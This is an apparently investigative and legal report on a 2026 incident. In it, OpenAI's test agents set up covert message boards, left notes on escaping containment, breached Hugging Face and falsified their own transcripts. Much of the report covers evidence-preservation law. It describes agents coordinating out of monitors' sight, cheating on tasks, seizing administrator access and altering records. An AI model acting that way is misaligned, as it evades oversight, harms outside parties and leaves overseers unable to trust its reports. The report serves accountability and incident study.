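Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on 8 July. They had a new message board by that afternoon, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

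The alert of 27 June is the most damaging of these for OpenAI. Responders identified the message board that day, yet OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not understand that the board existed or why agents' communication mattered. The information evidently did not reach those in charge when testing resumed. The attorneys general had called the volume of test data a danger, but in these cases staff saw the signs, drew the wrong conclusions and did not tell the right people.

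It is less clear what OpenAI understood when it cleared the first message board in early July. After two OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that the company had discovered the agents' messages and shut the operation down. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI had cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. Three weeks later, OpenAI wrote that clearing the board had been a side effect of rebuilding the service. The later version is more favorable to the company's leaders, because it means they did not knowingly restart tests after agents had been caught conspiring. The incident records from 5 to 7 July should show which version is right.

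OpenAI's concessions also vary in strength. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted the technical report's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary of the same day, OpenAI wrote that they "should have". That wording comes closer to admitting a mistake, so a lawyer for the states would quote the summary.

Casar slightly overstated the record when he wrote that OpenAI had let the evaluations continue after both alerts. That is accurate for 27 June. After 5 July, OpenAI made repairs before it resumed testing, but the repairs proved inadequate.

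Other signs involved Hugging Face itself. On 13 May an agent used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a missing file, and on 26 May agents used other exposed logins to create content on the site. OpenAI disclosed both episodes in August. It described the second as part of unrelated research and found no evidence connecting it to the July breach. In September The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that independent investigators had found agents compromising two user accounts on the platform and testing it for weaknesses. If that is right, Hugging Face was a target well before the period most of the letter covers. OpenAI has not said that its staff noticed this activity at the time, so it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was warned than the two alerts are.

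### The notes to "future versions": unresolved

The attorneys general gave the notes more prominence than any other warning sign, citing them as evidence and making them the subject of category 8. Reuters described the notes only briefly, reporting that an agent had left them "apparently for future versions of itself" in a part of OpenAI's infrastructure and that they explained how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints.

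The attorneys general quoted those words accurately and kept "apparently". But they replaced the reference to three unnamed people with an ellipsis and left out Reuters' caveat that it could not link the notes to the July breach. They then listed the notes among red flags that "preceded" the intrusion. The timing is correct, but listing the notes this way suggests a connection.

Some reporters explicitly linked the notes to the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web wrote that the states wanted every record of "the OpenAI agent that left itself notes", implying that the same agent had attacked Hugging Face. ITPro wrote that the notes concerned the agent's "attack chain". Reuters had not reported either claim.

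#### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI did not mention notes in its July posts, but at Black Hat and in the technical report it described leaving them as a practice that had grown over two months. The agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May happened to leave a file in a shared software service. On 12 May another agent, working on a different task, used the same service on purpose. It needed a missing file, reasoned that some other agent might have it, and left a message asking for an upload. Its written reasoning shows that it did not expect a reply.

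Other agents found such messages the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had gained access to the internet, partly by using information from the board. From 26 June, they were also sharing commands, results and login details on the board. After OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, agents started a new board by a different method and developed rules for it, such as how to address a message to a particular agent.

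The accounts differ slightly on when agents began leaving notes for each other. According to Axios' report of the Black Hat talk, an agent left a note for others within a day of 7 May. OpenAI's technical report treats the file of 8 May as incidental and dates the first message to 12 May. It also records that an agent had written a file to the service as early as 20 April, so an investigator looking for the first note should start in April.

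#### Who the notes were for

Whether these are the notes that Reuters described depends partly on whom the agent was writing for.

When a task is too long for an agent to keep everything in its context window, the agent saves its findings in notes to itself and reads them later in the same run. Developers expect this, and nobody would ordinarily consider it a warning sign unless the contents were alarming.

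A note to a later version is meant for a future run or a newer model. If it explains how to get around controls, that knowledge can outlast the agent that wrote it. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported an earlier case in its system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had seen an early version of that model write hidden notes to future instances of itself. Apollo's tests were designed to bring out deceptive behaviour, while OpenAI's agents left their notes during ordinary training and evaluation.

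A message to other agents is meant for separate runs, which may be working on unrelated tasks at the same time. The request of 12 May is a clear example. Such messages let agents combine their work, which is how 700 of them took part in one attack.

OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent saved something as external memory. Other agents then found it, inferred that they were not alone, and started using the same place to communicate. *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* had anticipated part of this. It argued that ordinary note-taking was the likelier explanation for what Reuters had described, because an agent that has left its sandbox may save a note wherever it is. It mainly recommended reading the transcripts, where an agent's reasoning might show whom it was writing for.

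Agents can also benefit from things that nobody meant to leave for them. On 19 July the model related to Astra regained its administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had trained while the first one existed. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit of improvised communication, so agents may have kept some of what they learned from the first board after its removal, even without a note.

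#### Whether they are the same notes

Reuters' sources were probably describing the message board, or something on it, because both accounts place the notes inside OpenAI's infrastructure before the breach and both involve instructions for getting past the company's controls. A reader of the forum post came to the same view and added the Black Hat disclosures beneath the post as an update on the notes.

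But the details do not match exactly. Reuters described a single case in which one agent apparently wrote for future versions of itself. OpenAI described many agents writing to one another, and it did not report in either of its August publications that an agent had addressed a note to its own successors. Reuters' sources may have seen an early part of the board and misjudged its audience, which the word "apparently" allows for. Or they may have been describing a separate incident that OpenAI has not disclosed.

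The second possibility became harder to dismiss in September, when it emerged that OpenAI had not disclosed every message board. Independent researchers found that agents had used DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, in the same way for about two months. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing advice on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent left a workaround on a backup page for the others. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* reported that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks, and the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the findings. The wiki posts cannot be the notes in Reuters' July report, because they were on an outside website,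 but category 8 covers any that meet its description.

The House members had asked OpenAI on 10 August to describe every instance of a model leaving notes or instructions for later ones, where it left them and how the company responded. OpenAI has described the message board in its public documents without saying whether it is what Reuters' sources saw. The text of the original notes, the date of each file and the transcript of the agent that wrote it would probably settle that question.

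## When the duty to keep evidence begins

A company may normally delete its own records, even notes and transcripts that an investigator would later want. Under American law, it must preserve them once it reasonably expects litigation in which they may matter, whether or not anyone has asked it to. OpenAI's duty therefore probably began two weeks before 3 August, when the attorneys general's letter to Altman made the duty very hard to deny.

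### How courts date the duty

In *Silvestri v. General Motors Corp*, Niemeyer (2001) wrote for a federal appeals court that the duty to preserve evidence covers the period before a lawsuit when a party "reasonably should know that the evidence may be relevant to anticipated litigation". Mark Silvestri had crashed his landlady's Chevrolet into a utility pole in November 1994, and the airbag did not inflate. His lawyer hired two crash experts, one of whom told him that General Motors needed to see the car, but nobody told the company. The car stayed damaged for about three months, until an insurer sold it to a firm that repaired it. General Motors learned of the accident almost three years later, when Silvestri sued. The trial judge dismissed the case because the evidence was gone, and the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

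Silvestri had received no letter telling him to keep the car, but he had a duty to keep it because his own side was planning to sue. He argued that the car wasn't his. Niemeyer answered that someone who cannot preserve evidence must at least tell the other side where it is or warn them that somebody may destroy it. The same reasoning would apply to files that OpenAI's agents left in accounts on other companies' services.

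The duty can also begin before anyone complains. Laura Zubulake, a trader at the bank UBS, filed a charge of sex discrimination with a federal agency on 16 August 2001 and sued six months later. UBS had lost several backup tapes of emails from that year. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (Scheindlin, 2003) dated the bank's duty to April 2001, four months before the charge, because almost everyone who worked with Zubulake recognised by then that she might sue. Colleagues had labelled emails about her as privileged although no lawyer received them, and her supervisor admitted that a lawsuit had been at the back of his mind. Scheindlin added that one or two worried employees would not generally be enough to create the duty for a whole firm.

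After the letter to Altman, it is much harder to dispute that OpenAI's duty had begun. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories wrote that OpenAI may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and that their offices were conducting a review. The duty can begin before anyone sues. Scheindlin treated the day Zubulake filed her charge, which was not yet a lawsuit, as the latest possible start of the bank's duty.

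The states' list of eleven categories does not determine how much OpenAI must keep. The legal blog post *A party is not required to preserve all its documents* (2015) describes an appeal by defendants whom a trial court had penalised for losing documents. The appeals court agreed with the defendants that the lower-court judges had used the wrong test, because they had not decided whether the defendants knew, or should have known, that the documents could be relevant. A court would be unlikely to penalise OpenAI for losing a record merely because the record fits the letter's very wide personnel category.

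### What a litigation hold has to do

According to Scheindlin, once a company expects litigation, it must suspend its routine deletion of documents and put a litigation hold in place. The hold covers relevant documents that exist on that day and any that staff create later, but not identical copies. It applies above all to the "key players", the people likely to have relevant information. At OpenAI these would include the engineers who ran ExploitGym, the on-call staff who handled the June and July alerts, and the leaders who let testing resume.

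A company does not have to keep everything. Scheindlin thought that requiring this would cripple large corporations, which are almost always involved in some lawsuit. She let them go on recycling backup tapes kept only for disaster recovery, unless a tape held a key player's documents that existed nowhere else. She also let companies choose how to preserve evidence. One option she suggested was a mirror image, a full copy of the computer system as it stood when the duty began. That would suit a machine that agents had broken into, since copying only its documents could miss traces of what had run there.

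A company must also make sure its staff obey the hold. UBS's lawyers told employees in August 2001 to keep everything relevant, and a year later told technicians to stop recycling tapes. Tapes still went missing and employees still deleted emails. In 2003 Scheindlin made UBS pay for questioning several witnesses again. Zubulake also asked for an adverse inference instruction, which lets jurors assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. Scheindlin refused because nothing suggested that the missing tapes would have helped Zubulake. By July 2004 she had changed her mind about some of the deleted emails and planned to give the instruction. ABA Journal's *Ideas From the Front* (2005) reports that she also expected lawyers to do more than tell a client that a hold exists.

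### The federal rule on lost data

Since December 2015, federal courts have dealt with lost electronic data under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule sets out what judges may do when a party has breached an existing duty to preserve evidence. It does not create that duty, as Grimm (2015) explained for the Federal Judicial Center. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the rule with its drafting committee's notes. A judge applying the rule works through five questions.

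1. Should the party have kept the data? The judge decides whether litigation was reasonably foreseeable when the data disappeared. If it was not, there is no sanction. A separate obligation to keep records does not settle the matter. A court had once ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT records in the New York Times's copyright case, for example, but that was a different dispute.
2. Did the party take reasonable steps to keep it? Judges consider the cost of preservation, the party's resources and its experience of litigation, so they would expect more of OpenAI than of a private individual. If the steps were reasonable, there is no sanction, even though the data is gone.
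3. Can anyone restore or replace the data? The judge may order further searches and decide who pays for them. If the data turns up elsewhere, there is no further sanction. Hugging Face's logs could replace some of OpenAI's records of the attack, but not an agent's written reasoning.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? Lawyers call this prejudice. If it did, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. These include barring the party from using a particular piece of evidence, or letting both sides tell the jury about the loss.
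5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then may the judge presume that the data was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must presume so, dismiss the case or enter judgment against the party by default. The judge does not have to find prejudice separately, and does not have to impose any of these penalties.

The main change was the requirement of intent. Scheindlin had applied the older law of her region, under which ordinary negligence could be enough for an adverse inference. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this, and *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that accepted negligence in at least some circumstances. The drafting committee sided with the courts that required more than negligence, reasoning that people who destroy evidence on purpose probably expect it to hurt them, while evidence lost by accident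 could have favoured either side. The rule did not change the law on physical evidence.

Deciding whether OpenAI took reasonable steps would be unusually difficult because its agents tried to alter the records of their own actions. The committee gave an attack by malicious software as an example of a loss outside a party's control, but added that judges may need to ask how far the party knew of such a risk and protected against it. If any of the agents' attempts succeeded, contrary to OpenAI's account, the company could argue that it was not responsible for what they destroyed. The argument would be weak for any loss after 20 July, when OpenAI knew what its agents could do. Rule 37(e) would not apply to records that agents destroyed before the duty began.

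### The rule applied to Google's staff chats

Google's litigation over its Play Store, the shop for Android apps, shows how a company can issue a litigation hold and still fail on every question. The game maker Epic Games sued in August 2020, and the court combined its case with similar complaints from users, developers and the attorneys general of many states. Google's staff often discussed business on an internal chat system, where one-to-one messages disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody turned the history on. Google told staff subject to the litigation hold to save relevant chats, but let each person decide which chats were relevant.

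In March 2023, Judge James Donato ruled that Google had a duty to keep relevant chats at least from the day Epic sued, and that it had not taken reasonable steps to do so. Google could have turned chat history on for everyone under the hold, and it had not checked whether they were following its instructions. Nobody could recover the lost messages. Staff had discussed matters at issue in the case in the surviving chats, so Donato found that the loss had harmed the plaintiffs. He also found that Google had acted with intent, because some employees had avoided leaving a record of sensitive conversations and Google had known about the problem and let the deletion continue.

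Donato could then have ended the case in the plaintiffs' favour, but he wanted the antitrust claims decided on their merits. He ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for the dispute and postponed any further penalty until he could see how much other evidence they had. In December 2023 he told Epic's jury that it could infer that the deleted chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic. In a later order, Donato (N.D. Cal., 2024) recalled that he had held an extensive inquiry, with witnesses and documents, before finding that Google "willfully failed to preserve" the chats.

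An AI company that deletes transcripts or staff messages by default faces the same danger. If its lawyers issue a legal hold but leave automatic deletion on, they are relying on every engineer to save the right files in time.

### State courts and criminal law

Rule 37(e) applies only in federal court, so the attorneys general may never need it. A state that sues under its own consumer law usually files in its own courts, where judges apply that state's rules on lost evidence.

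State rules on lost evidence can be harsher than the federal ones. In *Brookshire Brothers v. Aldridge* (2014), the Supreme Court of Texas, one of the fifteen states, generally required intent before a judge could tell jurors to hold lost evidence against a party. But it made an exception for a negligent loss that leaves the other side with no meaningful way to present its case. Texas also has a slightly different test for when the duty begins: when a party knows or reasonably should know that there is a "substantial chance" of a claim. Some states let a person bring a separate lawsuit over lost evidence, and the federal committee left such claims unaffected. In *Smith v. Atkinson* (2000), the Supreme Court of Alabama allowed one against an outsider who had negligently lost evidence for someone else's case, which gives OpenAI's contractors a reason to take the letter seriously too.

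Destroying records can also be a crime. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1519, sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation. The investigation need not have begun, because the law also covers acts in "contemplation of" one. Congress passed the law in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

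The law is relevant here because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July, reportedly to the FBI, which investigates computer crime. A manager at OpenAI who deleted transcripts to keep them from the FBI could therefore have committed a crime, even if no agent had yet contacted the company. An engineer who wiped a server only to stop an attack would not have, because the law requires intent to obstruct. The law covers only federal matters, so any liability for destroying records solely to frustrate Alabama's inquiry would come under state law.

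### Five possible dates for OpenAI

When OpenAI's responders found the internal compromise on 5 July, they knew of no outside victim who might sue. Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that a coalition of 42 states had served the company with a subpoena on 12 June. That subpoena dealt with matters such as advertising and how OpenAI keeps users engaged, so it gave the company little reason to keep records of hacking tests. The duty had probably not begun. Records from early July still matter because a company must keep whatever relevant material exists when its duty begins, however old it is.

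The case for 16 July depends on what OpenAI should have known. Hugging Face announced that day that it had hired forensic specialists to investigate an attack by AI agents. A lawyer for the states could argue that OpenAI, after its own alerts in June and July, should have checked at once whether the agents were its own. But the announcement did not identify the model, and the next day OpenAI still thought it might be a victim. The committee that drafted Rule 37(e) warned judges not to be misled by hindsight, and this argument relies heavily on it. A court would probably accept the date only if internal messages showed that key people at OpenAI already suspected a link.

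The duty to keep evidence most likely began on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had already reported the crime. Hugging Face might sue, and so might the owners of other accounts the agents had used. Because 42 states were already investigating OpenAI, it also had reason to expect that attorneys general might investigate the breach.

OpenAI's choice of advisers strengthens the case. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that it used outside lawyers and experts "retained to assist counsel", including CrowdStrike. In its public updates, it said it had worked with outside advisers since the "early days" of the response. Companies often hire experts through lawyers to keep the experts' findings confidential as work product, meaning material prepared in anticipation of litigation. If OpenAI claims that protection for a document from 22 July,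 it will struggle to argue that it did not expect litigation then. The contracts with the lawyers and experts, and the date of OpenAI's own litigation hold, would be the best evidence of when it began to expect litigation.

The hour when OpenAI discovered the connection with Hugging Face may matter as well as the day. OpenAI's responders shut down systems and removed accounts in the first hours of 20 July, and the company wiped and rebuilt machines as part of the same response. If they destroyed anything before someone made the connection, OpenAI could argue that it did not yet have a duty to keep it. The company's published timeline has no entry for that discovery.

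By 21 July the duty is difficult to dispute. After OpenAI's public admission that day, anyone the breach had harmed knew whom to sue.

The letter of 3 August probably widened the duty. A lawsuit by Hugging Face would have concerned the breach, so in July OpenAI had to keep records of the attack, the models involved and the failed sandbox. It had less reason to expect a dispute over complaints from staff about other tests, or notes that agents had left elsewhere. The attorneys general named those subjects in the letter, along with the kinds of law they had in mind. A court could therefore find that the duty began on 20 July for records of the breach and on 3 August for some of the other records. The drafting committee noted that early events often leave a party unsure how much it should keep.

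#### The case for a later date

OpenAI's best argument is that nobody had threatened to sue before 3 August. Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive had publicly shown goodwill. The two companies were investigating together, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to its models for security work. No regulator had announced an inquiry, and members of Congress had asked only for a briefing. The committee also told judges to consider how far a party was on notice that litigation was "likely", which is a higher standard than "possible". *Finding No Duty To Preserve, Court Denies Motion for Sanctions* describes a ruling in which the court likewise distinguished the point when a lawsuit becomes probable from the point when a party should reasonably have anticipated one. OpenAI could say that it was handling a technical failure with a cooperative partner and the letter was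 its first real warning.

The argument works fairly well against a claim by Hugging Face. It is weaker against the states, which do not need a complaint from the victim, and it leaves out the other people whose accounts the agents had used. OpenAI was also an experienced litigant with outside lawyers already at work. A company in that position would ordinarily expect some legal claim after admitting to a break-in that someone had reported to the police, even if it couldn't predict who would bring it.

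Whether the duty began on 20 July or 3 August could determine whether OpenAI faces consequences for a lost record. Suppose that OpenAI's systems automatically deleted certain logs after 14 days. A log from 9 July would have been deleted on 23 July. If the duty began on 20 July, OpenAI should have stopped the deletion, and a court could order measures to cure any harm. If it began on 3 August, OpenAI would face no sanction for the loss. If the systems deleted logs after seven days instead, the log would have been deleted on 16 July, before either date.

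The date also affects how a court would judge intent. A log that expired on 23 July, while engineers were still working out what had happened, looks like an oversight. If the same kind of log had expired on 10 August, a week after fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI in writing to preserve its records, OpenAI would have had a much harder time convincing a judge that it had simply forgotten to turn off automatic deletion.

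## Keeping the records of AI agents

Before a company can switch off automatic deletion, it has to find out which systems hold relevant records. This is harder for AI agents than for employees' emails, because a single run leaves traces in several systems controlled by different teams or companies. The company should first list the sources, then stop the deletion, copy the data before engineers repair anything, record who handles each copy, and finally verify the copies.

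### Listing the sources

| Record | What it can show | How it might disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | What an agent reasoned, what it did and what happened next | A storage system deletes old runs on a schedule |
| Message-board files | What agents told one another | Engineers rebuild the service that held them |
| Server and network logs | Which machine connected to which, when, and under whose login | New entries overwrite old ones |
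| Disk images (full copies of a machine's storage) | Files and traces that no log captured | Engineers wipe the machine first |
| Model weights | How the model behaves if someone repeats the test | Someone deletes the model or loses the encryption key |
| Training records | Where the model picked up a habit | Researchers clear out old experiments to save space |
| Staff messages | Who knew what, and who decided to carry on | Chat programs delete them, or people leave |
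| Copies held by others | Whether the company's own records are complete | Each holder follows its own deletion schedule |

The list of records to keep can easily be too narrow. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. Most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the main message board. Transcripts outside that sample also matter because they could show how many agents had the same impossible tasks and never joined the attack.

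The message board also held more than readable messages. OpenAI copied about 20 million files and folders from the part of the service that held the board. Some 1.2 million of them carried the prefix that agents used to mark messages, and METR reduced these to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 shared files. Most of the remaining entries seemed to be by-products of cheating, so they are evidence too. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the service. Agents had also passed files to each other on outside websites. A litigation hold limited to "the message board" would miss those exchanges.

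Weights and training records are less obvious forms of evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also suggests experiments that leave out parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. In this case the investigators could not run the unreleased model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Much of the training record evidently survives, since OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed millions of past runs and measured how often cheating occurred as training went on.

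Staff messages include the on-call discussion of 27 June and the approval to restart testing on 7 July. Investigations also create records. METR's investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used AI agents that wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from agents' reasoning, of which OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty word for word. The private report, the drafts and OpenAI's comments on them fall under the letter's category 4, which covers internal reviews and public statements.

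Several outsiders hold copies or related logs. Hugging Face has its own, and Modal, Modal's customer and the provider of the storage account that agents used may have theirs. CrowdStrike probably has working files. METR and Redwood Research may not have all the material they worked with, because they did their analysis on OpenAI's premises and left some of it there. Law enforcement may also hold records, since Hugging Face had reported the intrusion, as The Record noted. A company cannot make all of these parties keep their copies, but it can promptly ask them in writing to do so.

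### Stopping deletion

Turning off one retention setting is rarely enough to stop deletion, because logs overwrite themselves when they reach a certain size, storage systems remove old experiments when a team exceeds its quota, and engineers run clean-up scripts that the legal department doesn't know about. Someone has to ask the owner of each system what deletes data there. A simple check is to create a test file that is due to expire the next day and see whether it survives.

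Sandbox records are hard to preserve because many sandboxes exist only for the length of a run. Hugging Face described the attack as coming from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Once a sandbox closes, there may be no disk left to copy, leaving only whatever records it had already sent elsewhere. For runs still in progress, engineers need to export the logs before they close the sandbox. They can automate the export for later tests.

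### Copying before repairing

Security staff want to remove an intruder at once, and the surest way is often to wipe the machine and reinstall its software, but investigators want the machine copied first. OpenAI faced this conflict twice in July.

The first time, OpenAI seems to have managed both. On 5 July it took the compromised service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt service was running early the next morning. OpenAI told METR that the new service started without the old board's messages, though the preserved storage may still contain them. Some record of the messages survives, because OpenAI's timeline dates the first post to the minute. The preserved storage could be very valuable, since METR saw only one transcript from before the rebuild and no board messages from 26 June to 6 July.

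The situation was more urgent on 19 July, when agents had administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research systems and each hour spent copying disks could have given them another hour inside. OpenAI described the steps it took over the following days but mentioned making copies for only some of them.

| Containment step | What OpenAI disclosed about copies |
|---|---|
| Removed the agents' files from a storage account on an outside service | It preserved the files as part of the same process |
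| Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | It did not mention a copy in its report, but METR received a copy of the main board that OpenAI had collected on 20 July |
| Removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created | It did not mention a copy |
| Wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised | It did not mention a copy |
| Began rebuilding the affected cluster (a group of linked machines), a database and storage systems | It did not mention a copy |
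| Moved the unreleased model's weights to restricted storage | It kept the weights and removed the available copies from their original locations |

OpenAI did not say whether it had copied the machines before wiping them. This omission does not imply wrongdoing, because the company wrote its report to explain a security failure and had no particular reason to list its evidence. CrowdStrike also helped OpenAI, and such security firms routinely copy disks. OpenAI could still reconstruct the events of 19 July minute by minute, so a good deal of evidence survived, although central logs may have supplied most of that detail. An investigator can find out whether copies exist by asking for a list of the wiped machines, with the time of each wipe and the location of any disk image.

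According to the timeline, programs and storage that agents had created inside OpenAI's systems were deleted at 17:11 UTC on 19 July, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the test runs. OpenAI did not identify who or what deleted them. It may have been staff, which would mean they were responding earlier than the rest of the timeline suggests. If it was agents, the intruder destroyed the material and OpenAI could hardly have prevented the loss at that moment.

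Engineers can often contain a breach without destroying much. They can cut a machine off from the network but leave it running, which preserves its working memory, and then copy the memory before the disk. Many cloud systems can take a snapshot of a disk within minutes. If the machine has to return to service, engineers can rebuild it on a new disk and keep the old one. Disabling an account is usually safer than removing it, because its permissions and creation date stay on file. OpenAI handled the 311 repositories better in this respect than the 22 accounts, unless it exported the account details first. If there is no time for any of this, engineers should at least write down what they destroyed and why.

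Hugging Face had to make similar choices. Its 16 July disclosure describes rebuilding the compromised machines and replacing the affected credentials, so a court comparing the two companies' records would need to ask both about disk images.

Keeping one well-guarded copy of the weights mostly serves both safety and preservation. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the unreleased model's family, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still receiving a little traffic, so the first list of sources was evidently incomplete. OpenAI also began changing the encryption keys, and a mistake in that process could make the weights unreadable. Engineers should check that the restricted copy still loads before they remove the originals.

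Data that agents stole needs different treatment. For example, agents had downloaded a private 731 MB dataset to OpenAI's systems. Casar asked which of the data and credentials taken by its models OpenAI had kept, and where they had gone. Deleting all the stolen data would protect its owners but destroy proof of what the agents took. OpenAI could instead encrypt one copy, bar its own staff from opening it, and agree with Hugging Face on who may open it.

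### Recording and checking each copy

Lawyers call the history of a piece of evidence its chain of custody. For each copy of a record, that history should include which system the copy came from, who made it, when and with what tool, everyone who has received it since, and where it is now.

A court would need to know which set of records each of METR's conclusions depends on, because OpenAI supplied more records as the investigation went on. On their first visit to OpenAI, METR's investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. OpenAI then added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million marked entries. On the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. METR did not redo all of its earlier work with the larger set, and it flagged older findings in footnotes.

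Checksums are the standard way to verify a copy. A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. The person who makes the copy calculates the code for both the original and the copy, confirms that they match and writes the result in the custody record, so that anyone can repeat the calculation years later. Since December 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have allowed a qualified person to certify a copy in writing, usually based on matching checksums, so a technician may not have to testify.

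A matching checksum proves that a copy is the same as the original, but not that the original was accurate, complete or readable. METR identified 5,855 files on the message board and could decode 4,489 of them. Most of the others were incomplete or corrupted. A perfect copy of the board would include the same damaged files, so someone should open a sample of files from each source and note any that were already damaged.

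### What it costs

OpenAI has not published the size of these records, so the figures below are rough estimates. They are based on a storage price of $25 per terabyte per month ($300 per year), which is close to the list price of ordinary cloud storage, and on a size of four bytes per token, the small piece of text that a model processes. The assumed transcript length is consistent with METR's description of transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens.

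| Record | Assumption | Size | Cost per copy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 transcripts | 5 million tokens each | 24 GB | about $7 |
| 70,000 messages and files | 1.2 million entries of 250 bytes each | 0.3 GB | about 10 cents |
| All transcripts from the July evaluations | 50,000 runs of 5 million tokens each | 1 TB | $300 |
| Training transcripts | 5 million runs of 100,000 tokens each | 2 TB | $600 |
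| Disk images | 100 machines with 2 TB each | 200 TB | $60,000 |
| Model weights | 50 saved versions of 2 TB each | 100 TB | $30,000 |

The text is so cheap to store that the assumptions hardly matter. If the transcripts were ten times as long, storing all 1,200 would cost about $70 a year. Disk images and weights cost thousands of times more, and those estimates are less certain because the number of machines and the size of the model are guesses. Slower archive storage would reduce the bill considerably. Taking a machine out of service to copy its disk may cost more than storing the image.

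Reading the records costs far more than keeping them. METR estimated that it used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models in six days to analyse its 1,300 transcripts and the message board. OpenAI could reasonably object to the cost of reviewing every transcript for the states, but not to the cost of storing them. It would have a better case on cost for keeping images of only some machines, such as those that agents controlled, and logs from the rest.

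### How far to trust a transcript

An agent's transcript is the closest thing to a witness statement from it, but it can be incomplete. METR found that most of its transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, because the agents' computing environments sometimes restarted from an earlier state and the most recent part of the transcript was lost. METR estimated that 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board was missing for this reason. After one restart, an agent found its own messages and did not remember sending them.

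Other transcripts stop too early. A large share of the agents on the board ended at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. The investigators did not know why, but suspected that an outside process had stopped them. Even a complete transcript may leave out later events, because a program that an agent started can keep running by itself, and only server logs would reliably record what it does. In one case such a program posted to the board about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

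The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they tested the method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was around nine hours. Their results fit OpenAI's timeline well, although they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. They placed the discovery of exposed Hugging Face logins at about 09:40 on 10 July and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 the next day. OpenAI gives 09:41 and 16:07. Both accounts rely on OpenAI's data, so the match supports the method more than the underlying records. OpenAI looked up exact times for 20 actions when the investigators asked, so at least some precise times exist elsewhere and are worth preserving.

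In about 7% of METR's transcripts, some agents also falsified entries in their own records, although OpenAI wrote that it saw no effect on the logs available to its monitors. An investigator should therefore check important entries against a server log or another company's records.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts themselves, so they delegated most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. These agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. METR could not rule out that the reviewing agents had misled it. Keeping the raw transcripts would let somebody repeat the analysis later with a different model.

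### Looking for gaps

A reviewer can begin by plotting the number of entries per hour in each source. If the network logs have many entries for an hour when the transcripts have none, something is missing or the clocks are out of sync. The same plot can reveal a deletion schedule, for example if every log begins exactly 14 days before the litigation hold.

METR ran a stronger test by taking 100 random messages from the board and searching for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, 15 of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to agents in the roughly 285 transcripts they had. OpenAI later traced six, and it repeated the test with about 300 messages clearly about the attack, of which it could trace only a quarter. METR and OpenAI concluded that the set of transcripts contained a minority of the relevant activity.

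OpenAI still had the missing transcripts. It had chosen the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, and that search left out most of the relevant agents. After OpenAI supplied the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them. They linked another six to an agent or its program without finding the action, and could not explain the remaining one. A gap in the records a company hands over may therefore come from a poor search, and a reviewer should ask how the company chose them before accusing it of deleting any.

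A mismatched checksum also needs an explanation before anyone draws conclusions. Somebody may have opened the file in a program that changed it slightly, or exported the same data in a different format. The custody record should show when the change happened. If it doesn't, the reviewer can compare the file with the earliest copy line by line.

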